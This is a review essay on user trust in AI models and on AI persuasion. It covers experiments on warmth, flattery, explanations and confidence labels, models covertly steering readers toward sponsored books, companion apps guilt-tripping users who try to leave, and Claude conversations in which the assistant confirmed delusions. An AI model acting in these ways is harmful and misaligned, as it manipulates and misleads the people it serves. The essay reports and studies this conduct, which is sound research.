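Some earlier research found that people relied on machines too little. In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described algorithm aversion. People who had seen a forecasting algorithm make mistakes often chose a human forecaster instead, even when the algorithm was more accurate. In 2019 Logg, Minson and Moore reported the opposite, algorithm appreciation, in which people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. The two findings are compatible if people have high expectations of algorithms at first and are then put off by seeing them fail.

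Experiment 4 by Jones and colleagues is consistent with both algorithm aversion and over-reliance. The AI's success rate in persuading people was 55 per cent when it had a record of being wrong half the time, instead of 90 per cent, while a similar record made little difference for human advisors. Algorithm aversion predicts this asymmetry. Yet the AI that had been wrong half the time still persuaded about as many people as a human who had always been right. On questions with two possible answers, an advisor that is right half the time is no better than a coin toss, so people were still relying on the AI too much.

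Experts may be more prone to underreliance, because they have their own judgements to defend. Bean and colleagues cite research in which doctors with a language model diagnosed only marginally better than doctors without one, and worse than the model alone. This would clearly be underreliance if the doctors saw the model's correct diagnosis and rejected it, but they may have failed to get it from the model, as many of the lay users did.

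Leaving an assistant unused is not necessarily a mistake. In the second study by Shaw and Nave, 170 of 485 people consulted the assistant once or never. The assistant was right on only half the puzzles, and the people in this group who had no time limit also solved about half, so they lost little by rarely or never using it. A researcher who counted only how often people used the assistant would have wrongly treated this as a mistake.

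### What laboratory tasks can and cannot show

Experimenters can show what causes a change in reliance because they assign people to conditions at random. Records of ordinary use could not easily show that feedback changes reliance, since people who look up the right answer afterwards probably differ in other ways from people who don't. In Experiment 3, Jones and colleagues chose at random who got feedback.

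Experiments can't show how often people come to harm, because the experimenters decide how often the assistant is wrong. Suppose people accept 80 per cent of the wrong answers they get, roughly as in the puzzle study. They then act on an error in 1.6 per cent of cases if the assistant is wrong 2 per cent of the time, and in 16 per cent if it is wrong 20 per cent of the time. Experiments can at best estimate the 80 per cent, and even that could change with the error rate, since people who rarely see errors may stop looking for them.

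Most of these tasks also prevented participants from checking answers elsewhere, which is a user's best defence against bad advice. Jones and colleagues told participants not to consult outside sources and excluded those who admitted doing so. Outside a study, someone who doubts an assistant's answer about ibuprofen can read the leaflet in the packet or ring a pharmacy. On the other hand, participants may have been more alert than users at home, because they knew they were in a study, and Jones and colleagues had told theirs that the advisor might be wrong and that they should think critically.

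The feedback in these experiments was also immediate and always correct, which is rare elsewhere. Jones and colleagues point out that outcomes in ordinary life may come late, have several causes, or never show who was right. People sometimes draw the wrong conclusion from them. If the man on warfarin takes one ibuprofen tablet on an assistant's advice, he will probably not bleed. That would look like evidence that the advice was sound, and he might take the tablets more often.

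## Experiments: how the style and presentation of answers change trust

Users who never learn whether an answer was right can judge it only by what they already know and what they see on the screen. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (Liao and Sundar, 2022) calls the features that people take as signs that a system deserves trust "trustworthiness cues". People with enough time and knowledge may examine an answer's content, but others take shortcuts, such as assuming that an answer with links is well researched. A shortcut works only if the cue appears more often on good answers than on bad ones, and developers can add a friendly tone or a confident explanation to either.

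A feature can raise trust in right answers, in wrong answers or in both. Suppose users accept 60 per cent of an assistant's right answers and 50 per cent of its wrong ones. If a friendlier tone raises these figures to 70 and 60, users trust the assistant more but are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If links instead raise acceptance of right answers to 65 per cent and lower acceptance of wrong ones to 40 per cent, the gap grows from 10 points to 25, and users tell the two apart better.

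Making users more likely to accept both right and wrong answers isn't always bad. With an assistant that is right 95 per cent of the time, the friendlier tone would lead users to accept 9.5 more right answers and 0.5 more wrong ones per hundred answers. With an assistant that is right half the time, they would accept five more of each. Many of the experiments on style and presentation used assistants that were wrong half the time or always, which makes any rise in trust look worse than it would be with a more accurate assistant.

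### Warmth and conversational tone

Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, asked 477 people to try what they described as a new health assistant. (Maggie Liao is not the Liao of the 2022 paper.) Each person sent one question from a prepared list, and the assistant replied with false information, in a more conversational style for some people than for others. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports that one of the false claims was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy. People found the false information more credible when the style was more conversational. Liao and Sundar's explanation is that people usually think of machines as mechanical and incapable of subjective judgement, and that a chatty style keeps this idea from coming to mind. Since every answer was false, the experiment can't show whether the style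 would raise trust in true answers as much.

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) tested right answers as well as wrong ones in *The Decision to Verify*. They gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions, such as which man-eating animal has killed the most people, along with chatbot answers that were wrong half the time. Some participants got neutral answers. Others got warm rewrites with the same facts, which began with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to explore the topic further.

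Warmth roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with a wrong answer, and it raised the odds for right answers almost as much. Someone who would have accepted half of the neutral chatbot's answers would have accepted about two-thirds of the warm one's, whether they were right or wrong. The two estimates are so close that warmth probably increased agreement in general, although Yazan and colleagues emphasise the wrong answers because only that effect reached statistical significance. Both effects were close to the threshold. Even a general increase is uncertain, because the effect was smaller and not significant when the researchers analysed all the answers together. Warmth made no detectable difference to how many questions people got right.

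The facts stayed the same in that experiment, but training a model to be warm may also change the facts it gives. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models, including GPT-4o, on real conversations that they had rewritten to sound warmer. They asked the models about medicine, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The warm models' error rates were on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals', and 11 points higher when users stated a false belief along with the question. In one example, a user who felt down wrote that the Earth was flat, and the warm model sympathised and agreed.

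Training three of the models on cold rewrites of the same conversations caused no such consistent decline, so the warmth seems to be responsible, not the retraining. The models are old, and developers may since have found ways to avoid the problem. Where it remains, it would be hard to notice, because the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model on one test. If warmth also makes people agree with the assistant more, their trust rises while its reliability falls, which is the opposite of warranted trust as Jacovi and colleagues define it.

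### Flattery

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, the first of which varied an AI's tone separately from whether it endorsed the user's behaviour. In that experiment, 804 people imagined being in a dispute adapted from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the person whose place they took to be in the wrong. Participants read an AI reply that either endorsed or criticised that person's behaviour, in either a warm or a machine-like style. In the second experiment, 801 people read similar replies, which the researchers attributed to either an AI or a human. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds.

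Across the three experiments, people rated the endorsing replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality than the critical ones. In the first and third, they also reported 6 to 8 per cent more trust in the AI's ability, 6 to 9 per cent more in its integrity, and a 13 per cent greater willingness to come back with similar questions. The increases in trust were roughly half a point on a seven-point scale. People who read endorsing replies also felt more in the right and were less willing to apologise or make amends. In the imagined disputes, the forum had already judged the behaviour wrong, so the endorsing replies that increased trust in the AI were probably bad advice.

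Participants often described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "fair", so many of them evidently didn't see its replies as flattery. In the second experiment, participants who considered the adviser more objective were also more influenced by its endorsement. People in that experiment said they trusted a reply less if they believed an AI had written it, but it changed their view of the dispute just as much.

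In Cheng and colleagues' study, a warm style alone had no significant effect on trust, ratings of quality or willingness to return. This is hard to reconcile with the result in *Chat but Verify*, but the tasks may explain the difference. Liao and Sundar's participants asked about health and had little besides the style of the answer to judge it by. Cheng and colleagues' participants wanted to know if they had behaved well, so whether the AI took their side may have mattered far more to them than its tone.

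Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement only with criticism. When they tried neutral replies, readers often took these as approval. The experiments therefore can't separate a liking for flattery from a dislike of criticism. They also don't show how people respond when endorsement is deserved. The effect on ratings still matters because developers use people's ratings to train AI systems.

### Explanations

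Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers without helping them spot the wrong ones. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people hard factual questions, along with answers from a fictional model called Theta. When an answer came with an explanation, people relied on it more, whether it was right or wrong. They were also more confident in their final answers and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question.

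Explanations that contradicted themselves were an exception. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers did this, and people relied on those answers less than on wrong answers with a consistent explanation or none. Kim and colleagues didn't plant the contradictions, which arose when they generated the text, so the three answers may also have differed from the others in some other way.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared several kinds of explanation. They recruited 125 people who had finished high school and gave each eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. Participants were meant to understand the explanations but mostly be unable to solve the problems themselves. The AI's answer was right for four problems and wrong for the other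 four. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement, on top of a fixed payment.

The researchers assigned 25 people at random to each of five groups. One group saw only the AI's answer. A second also saw a one-sided explanation, which another model wrote afterwards to argue that the answer was correct. A third saw the reasoning trace, the long working text that some models generate before they answer. A fourth saw a summary of that trace, which is closer to what leading companies show their users. The fifth saw arguments both for and against the answer.

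| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap between the two | Accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% | 6 points | 47% |
| One-sided explanation | 74% | 58% | 16 points | 44% |
| Reasoning trace | 75% | 54% | 21 points | 42% |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% | 15 points | 44% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 21 points | 41% |

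One-sided explanations raised the share of answers that people judged correct from 57 to 66 per cent, although only half the answers were correct. When people saw arguments both for and against an answer, that share stayed at 57 per cent, but they accepted more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones. They rejected 53 per cent of the wrong answers, the highest share of any group, compared with 46 per cent in the group that saw only the answer.

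Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations increased false trust, but their figures don't support this for traces. They define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. This was highest, at 47 per cent, in the group that saw no explanation. They suggest that people in this group knew too little to judge an answer without one. The other common measure, the share of wrong answers that people accepted, was 54 per cent both with traces and with no explanation. One-sided explanations raised this measure by four points, but they raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points.

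The paper also describes two-sided arguments as the only format that led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the bare answer did, but summaries also did both, by smaller margins. Traces and two-sided arguments tied for the highest overall share of correct judgements, at 60.4 per cent.

With only 25 people in each group, most of these differences are uncertain. Each group judged about a hundred wrong answers, and the group shown two-sided arguments caught about seven more of them than the group shown no explanation. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about three times in ten, even if each person's eight judgements were independent of each other, which they probably weren't. The group shown traces accepted more right answers, and that difference is less likely to be due to chance.

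The equal results for traces and two-sided arguments also depend on the AI being wrong half the time. If the assistant were right 95 per cent of the time, and people accepted its right and wrong answers as often as they did in the experiment, they would judge about 74 per cent of its answers correctly with traces and 67 per cent with two-sided arguments. Someone who accepted every answer would get 95 per cent. Two-sided arguments would still be better where missing one error does far more harm than rejecting several correct answers, as when the error is to call a dangerous combination of drugs safe.

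People were poor judges of which explanations helped them. They said that 83 per cent of the one-sided explanations helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, even though a different model had written these afterwards. They said the same of only 57 per cent of the actual traces. People accepted 87 per cent of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 36 per cent when they didn't, but they judged fewer answers correctly when they found it helpful (56 per cent, compared with 67 per cent). People seem to be less careful when an explanation makes sense to them, so developers who choose explanations by asking users what helps may choose the most persuasive ones.

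### Source links and stated confidence

Source links did better than explanations in Kim and colleagues' experiment. People who could click through to sources relied more on right answers and less on wrong ones. Explanations increased reliance on right answers by a larger amount, but they also increased reliance on wrong answers. Links let people verify an answer, and Fok and Weld identified verification as the way an explanation can improve decisions.

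Links can help in this way only if they lead to good evidence and people open them. Yazan and colleagues' chatbot always gave links, and a browser extension recorded which pages participants visited. Only 1 per cent of the ordinary web pages they opened were ones the chatbot had linked to. Participants presumably found most of the rest through their own searches, which the researchers had made easy with a button. AI systems also sometimes cite pages that don't exist or don't support the claim, and a reader who sees the links without opening them may trust such an answer more.

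Another approach is to tell users how confident the model is. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Several of the researchers worked at Meta, which has its own AI assistant. Each participant saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medicine. Half of the answers were wrong, some dangerously. One gave doses of up to 7,400 milligrams a day for a blood-pressure drug, when the correct answer gave a maximum of 2,400.

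Some screenshots had a label of high or low confidence, others a figure of 85 or 30 per cent, and others a row of source icons, with or without wording that expressed confidence or doubt. The researchers varied the stated confidence separately from whether the answer was right, so it carried no information about accuracy. On a five-point scale of perceived accuracy, high confidence raised ratings from 3.62 to 3.77, for right and wrong answers alike. Being right raised ratings by the same amount, from 3.62 to 3.77.

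Confidence labels may still be useful. In Steyvers and colleagues' simulation, wording that matched a model's internal confidence helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Warren and colleagues' labels couldn't have helped because they were unrelated to accuracy, so their experiment shows the effect of unreliable labels.

Users also have to understand what "confidence" means. Of the eight AI users Warren and colleagues interviewed, some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the proportion of the answer that was accurate. One assumed that high confidence meant the AI had already checked its work and she didn't need to, so a label meant to encourage checking could lead her to skip it.

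The effects on trust disappeared once Warren and colleagues told participants whether the answer was right, because that then mattered more than everything else. When the answer was wrong, participants' trust fell more if the chatbot had expressed high rather than low confidence. A developer that labels its chatbot's answers too confidently may therefore gain a little trust at first and lose more later.

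### Remedies that lower trust in every answer

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested three remedies for misplaced trust. The simplest was a disclaimer that encouraged people to verify the AI's advice. The second highlighted the words the model was least certain about, and the third replaced the direct answer with guidance from which people had to work it out. The 400 participants solved two logic problems from a law-school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that could be good or bad, and then answered again, earning a bonus for accuracy.

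All three remedies reduced overreliance, but mostly by making people rely less on the AI overall, so they also rejected more good advice. Bo and colleagues counted reliance as appropriate when people followed advice that was better than their own answer and ignored advice that was worse. By this standard, only the disclaimer helped, and only on the logic problems. Highlighting had the least effect on reliance and gave people a worse impression of the AI. Replacing the answer with guidance made people better at sticking to their own correct answers, but they took considerably longer. In some conditions, people's confidence rose more after they wrongly followed or rejected the advice than after they chose well.

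A warning that reduces reliance on correct and incorrect answers alike helps only if people relied on the assistant too much to begin with. A warning can also fail to lower trust. Liao and Sundar showed some participants a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect, and the icon alone didn't make false health claims seem less credible.

Designers can also make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Bo and colleagues required this of everyone, including the comparison group, because they expected people who saw the advice immediately to rely on it too heavily. Their experiment therefore can't show whether the requirement works. They cite earlier research on other kinds of AI in which delays or the removal of direct recommendations made people think harder about a task.

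Answering before seeing the assistant's answer is at best a partial protection. Jones and colleagues also had everyone answer first, and many people who got no feedback still abandoned a correct answer they had been confident in. The method also suits only some uses of an assistant. A student can attempt a problem before asking for help, but someone who wants to know whether two drugs interact may have no initial answer to give.

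### Remedies that help people tell answers apart

A remedy helps people tell correct answers from incorrect ones if it gives them information about the particular answer they are reading. Source links helped in Kim and colleagues' experiment, and arguments for and against may have helped in Palod and colleagues' much smaller one. Liao and Sundar tested a more direct method, a button that let users check whether evidence supported the assistant's claim. Clicking was required for some participants and optional for others, nearly half of whom clicked. Participants who clicked the button found the false information less credible.

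People who chose to click may have been more doubtful from the start, though this can't explain the result when everyone had to click. A more serious limitation is that all the health information was false, so a button that made people doubt everything would have produced the same result as one that helped them tell true claims from false ones. To distinguish the two, the researchers would need to include some true answers and see whether people who checked those answers trusted them more.

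Checking also helps only if people check the answers that are wrong. Yazan and colleagues found that people were no more likely to open a website when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. Whether people checked depended far more on their habits than on the question. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. In Warren and colleagues' survey of 1,000 American AI users, only 39 said they never verified AI answers, but someone who checks occasionally could still have skipped all six questions in Yazan and colleagues' study.

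Yazan and colleagues found that people who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to look at other sources. But they measured trust only after the task, as Shaw and Nave did, so relying on the chatbots may have led people to trust them.

Consulting other AI tools made people slightly more accurate, but visiting a larger number of ordinary websites did not. The researchers had chosen questions on which sources conflict and search results mislead, so the result probably understates the value of checking in general. A person who looks up a well-documented drug interaction, for example, is likely to find the right answer quickly.

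Knowing more about AI may help too. In the same experiment, people who rated themselves as more familiar with chatbots and related terms did better when the chatbot was wrong and not detectably worse when it was right. More trusting people did better when the chatbot was right but worse when it was wrong, and the two effects cancelled out overall. Teaching people how chatbots fail might therefore help more than telling them to trust chatbots less, but the experiment didn't test teaching, and the people who already knew more may have differed in other ways.

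## Experiments: can a trusted assistant steer its users?

People who know how chatbots fail may still be steered by an assistant that works well but serves somebody else. Researchers measure this influence by giving an assistant an aim, such as selling a product or defending a policy, and comparing its users with people whose assistant has no such aim.

### Sponsored books

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to each choose a book that they expected to receive. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as "sponsored". One group used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first. The others each talked to one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the model showed them a row of suggestions.

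In the mildest chat version, sponsored books came first but the model described every book neutrally. In the second, the researchers told the model to persuade people to choose a sponsored book. The third kept that instruction but warned people beforehand and labeled the books "Sponsored". In the fourth, the researchers told the model to hide what it was doing. Each group had about 400 people.

| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
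|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model persuades | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat, model persuades, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model persuades and hides it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the average share of the books each person named as promoted that were actually sponsored. People who noticed no bias scored zero. Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20 per cent of the time. Compared with that baseline, listing sponsored books first had little effect, but persuasion had a large one. Only 22 per cent of people exposed to persuasion without a warning reported any bias.

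The models praised the sponsored books, but making the other books less appealing seems to have worked better. People were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the model had added caveats to its descriptions of the others or had described them flatly. The models often embellished but seldom invented facts. Much of this still counts as manipulation, because people were comparing an enthusiastic description with a deliberately dull one and didn't know why the two differed.

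The effect of the warning and labels is uncertain. Salvi and colleagues recruited the labelled group two weeks after the unlabelled one, and the 5.7-point gap could be due to chance. The true effect could plausibly be anything from a drop of about 12 points to none. Even with a 12-point drop, about half the readers would have chosen a sponsored book.

It is harder to say whether the steering harmed anyone. After choosing, participants could swap their book for a dollar. About a third kept the book, with no reliable difference between the groups, so people the model had steered seemed to value their choices as much as anyone else. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the swap again. In the three persuasion groups, the share who kept the book fell by about five percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it.

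A few of these readers apparently regretted deferring to the assistant once they learned whom it served, as people should if misplaced trust does much harm. But the share fell just as far among those who had seen the labels all along. Some may have been reacting to the debriefing, which described the experiment as a study of manipulation. The choice also mattered little to most participants. Two-thirds preferred a dollar to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40, so they had little reason to resist a recommendation.

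### Hidden aims and difficult goodbyes

An earlier experiment, *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024), also found that a shopping assistant could shift people's preferences between two products, though the purchase was hypothetical. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) tested whether AI agents could steer people toward harmful options. Its 233 participants rated a set of options, talked to an agent and rated the options again. Those whose agent had a covert aim shifted toward the harmful options and away from the beneficial ones.

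Also giving the agent a set of established manipulation techniques did not increase the harm, though a trial of this size could have missed a modest difference. The result fits the book experiment, in which models given a simple instruction to promote some books found their own ways to do it.

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, and their makers have an interest in keeping users online. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), researchers had GPT play the user on six apps, including Character.ai and Talkie, and say goodbye after four replies with a message such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 1,200 responses and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics. Some chatbots implied that leaving would hurt them, some pressed the user with questions, and some ignored the goodbye. In the paper's experiments with real people, manipulative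 replies kept participants chatting for longer, mainly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment.

These tactics can work even if the user doesn't believe the chatbot is accurate. Someone can stay in the conversation because they feel guilty or want to argue, while doubting everything the chatbot has told them. Lowering people's trust in AI would therefore do little to protect them from these tactics.

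### Political opinions

The largest experiments concern politics. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, recruited 76,977 British adults to discuss one of 707 political positions with a language model that argued for it. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. On average, they moved 9.4 points further toward the model's position than a control group did. For GPT-4o, a bit over a third of the effect remained a month later.

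The researchers also varied how the models argued. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved people most, by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the person's moral values were less effective than that simple instruction. Tailoring the argument to what the model knew about the person added less than half a point, which counts against the fear that an assistant will persuade people mainly by exploiting what they have told it.

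This looks like persuasion by reasons, but the instruction to use more facts also made the claims less accurate. In one version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent. The false claims seem to have been a by-product rather than the cause of the persuasion, because when the researchers told a model to make information up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

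Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared how well newer models and people persuade. Talking to an AI moved opinions about 13 points more than a chat about something non-political did. Debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition moved them 8.3 points, and ordinary people 4.7. In a separate experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

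The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Across all the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did. Participants' sense that the other party had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false.

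After a median of ten months, 1.9 points of the AI's 12.9-point effect remained, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This is evidence against one reason for calling the AI manipulative even when its claims are true. A person who gets almost 300 words within a second of sending a message can hardly weigh each claim, so the volume might overwhelm their judgement. But people tend to lose opinions that they haven't thought through, so if that had happened, the AI's effect should have faded faster than the human effect.

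### When persuasion corrects a belief

The same ability can make people's beliefs more accurate. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo then answered those reasons with evidence, while a control group talked to it about something else. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the drop lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker reviewed a sample of 128 claims made by the model and rated 127 true and one misleading.

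These participants had good grounds for changing their minds, but the outcome depended on the aim the researchers had given the model. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) cite other research in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs. If a person would follow a model either toward the truth or away from it, their trust isn't warranted in Jacovi and colleagues' sense, even when the model is right.

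### Does trust cause the effect?

None of the results so far shows that trust caused the persuasion, because a good argument can convince even someone who distrusts the speaker. To isolate the effect of trust, researchers would have to make one group trust the assistant more than another, give both groups the same arguments, and compare how much their views changed, which few experiments do.

Some experiments vary what people are told about the source of a message. In a follow-up to the conspiracy study, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to a human expert. Beliefs changed by similar amounts in both groups. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a similar finding, that labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Cheng and colleagues' experiment on personal disputes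 is more informative because it also measured trust. The AI label lowered trust in a reply without reducing its influence.

That is fairly direct evidence against trust as the cause, but it concerns trust in AI in general. Jones and colleagues varied the record of a specific advisor. People who saw evidence that the advisor had failed before were clearly less swayed by its false arguments, whether or not that evidence changed how they felt about it.

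Most people in the book experiment still chose a sponsored book when "Sponsored" labels revealed why the model was promoting it. Salvi and colleagues suggest that readers noticed which books were sponsored but didn't connect this with how the model described them. If so, the labels may have barely affected people's trust in the descriptions.

Studies that only measure trust are weaker evidence of whether it lets an assistant steer its users. *Personalized to Persuade* found a small link between belief in the AI's competence and changed decisions, but this may be because competent people recognise a competent adviser, or because a third factor explains both.

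Trust could also be essential to persuasion without showing up in any of these comparisons. Thirty-seven factual claims in 15 minutes can persuade only someone who accepts most of them without checking. If nearly all the participants did that, differences in trust between them would predict little, although a person with no trust at all might not have been persuaded. Nguyen's account of trust as an unquestioning attitude describes this kind of trust better than a questionnaire score does. Trust of this kind would also explain why a general label changed so little and proof of past errors changed so much.

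### Advertising in assistants

Some assistants now have commercial sponsors. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026, for adults on its free tier and cheaper Go subscription. By 21 October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, the ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them.

OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and that each ad is labeled and kept separate from the answer. The company chooses ads based on the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the ads the user has responded to. Advertisers don't see the chats, only totals such as views and clicks. When the test began, OpenAI also ruled out ads near sensitive topics such as health and politics, a rule that would cover the man asking about warfarin. Free users can turn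 ads off if they accept fewer messages a day.

In March, OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" but gave no figures. Trust could stay steady because the answers are independent, or because they aren't and nobody has noticed, as in the book experiment.

Google shows ads in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine. Sood (2026), in *Google AI Mode is getting more ads*, reports that Google extended them to ten more countries in October and began showing them after follow-up questions in the United States, under a "Sponsored" label. Google's separate assistant, Gemini, may also get ads. Early in OpenAI's ad test, Search Engine Journal reported that Google had twice denied plans for ads in Gemini, while Anthropic was using its refusal to run ads as a selling point. In December, however, Dosi (2026), in *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni*,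 described a Google DeepMind job listing that suggests Gemini will show ads based on users' conversations.

### From the laboratory to products

OpenAI says it doesn't let sponsors influence ChatGPT's answers. If it keeps that promise, ordinary ChatGPT ads resemble the neutral version of the bookshop more than the persuasive one. In the neutral version, 27 per cent of readers chose a sponsored book, close to the 20 per cent expected by chance. The 61 per cent in the persuasive version shows what a company could achieve by letting sponsors influence the answers.

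A newer format is closer to the persuasive version. In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, which people can talk to after clicking a company's ad. 최 (2026), in *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험*, reports that these conversations are clearly labelled and kept separate from ChatGPT's own answers. The nearest comparison is the bookshop with warnings and labels, where 56 per cent chose a sponsored book. But someone who clicks on an ad knows which company the agent works for, and can go back to ChatGPT for another opinion.

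Other differences make the laboratory effects hard to generalize to everyday use. The political conversations lasted 9 to 14 minutes on average, and few people would argue about policy with a chatbot for that long unless paid. Salvi and colleagues asked participants not to look books up online, which shoppers can normally do. On the other hand, they chose the sponsored books at random, whereas an advertiser would aim each book at the readers most likely to want it. Participants also used the assistant only once. Someone who consults the same one every day might come to trust its recommendations more, or might notice that it keeps suggesting the same shop.

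## Conversation records: when users hand over their judgement

People who use an assistant every day ask it things that few experimenters would, such as whether to leave a husband. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed a random sample of about 1.5 million conversations with Claude on its consumer service, Claude.ai, between 12 and 19 December 2025, to see how often such conversations go wrong. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which develops Claude.

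The researchers looked for what they call situational disempowerment. People are disempowered to the extent that they have false beliefs about their situation, make value judgements that don't reflect their own values, or act against those values. The paper's example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a local forest. An assistant could convince them that the forest is only scrubland. It could pressure them, without their noticing, into putting the economy first when they care more about nature. Or they might know the facts and what they value but, because they are short of time, send the authorities a comment the assistant wrote that doesn't express their view.

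This definition covers ordinary mistakes as well as loss of autonomy. A man whose assistant wrongly tells him that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin counts as disempowered, because he now believes something false. The definition also assumes that people's values are settled enough that a judgement can depart from them. A woman wondering whether to retrain as a nurse may still be working out what she values as she talks to the assistant.

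Since a transcript seldom reveals someone's values, Sharma and colleagues mainly measured disempowerment potential, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could lead to disempowerment. The potential for distorted beliefs is severe if, for example, the assistant confirms a delusion. The potential for distorted value judgements is severe if the user systematically leaves moral questions to the assistant, and the potential for distorted actions is severe if the user hands over many decisions in different parts of life. The researchers also looked for four "amplifying factors" that might make disempowerment more likely: treating the assistant as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it to get through the day, and vulnerability, such as being in a crisis.

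To protect users' privacy, AI models read the conversations. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded those with little relevance, such as routine coding, which left 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each of these from none to severe on every scale and described what had happened in it. The researchers used software to group similar descriptions and summarise each group.

### How often, and about what

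The table gives approximate rates from Anthropic's own summary of the study.

| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential for distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Potential for distorted value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Potential for distorted actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Vulnerability | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 300 |
| Attachment | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 1,200 |
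| Dependence | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Treating the AI as an authority | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |

Severe cases were rare, but assistants have many conversations. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs if its rate were the same as Claude's.

The overall rates are low partly because people use Claude so much for programming. About 40 per cent of the conversations involved software development, and fewer than 1 per cent of those had moderate or severe disempowerment potential of any kind. The paper puts the rate at about 8 per cent for relationships and lifestyle, and about 5 per cent each for society and culture and for health and wellness. A chart in Anthropic's summary shows slightly higher figures. Someone who mostly asks Claude about their marriage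 is therefore much more likely to have a conversation with this potential than the average suggests.

Where users' beliefs were at risk of distortion, the assistant seldom invented facts. It more often agreed with what the user already thought, or was far too definite about things nobody could know, such as whether a glance or an emoji meant that someone was in love. In some severe cases, it confirmed that family members or intelligence agencies were persecuting the user. These users typically asked for confirmation, got it, and built further beliefs on it, so the distortion tended to grow during the conversation.

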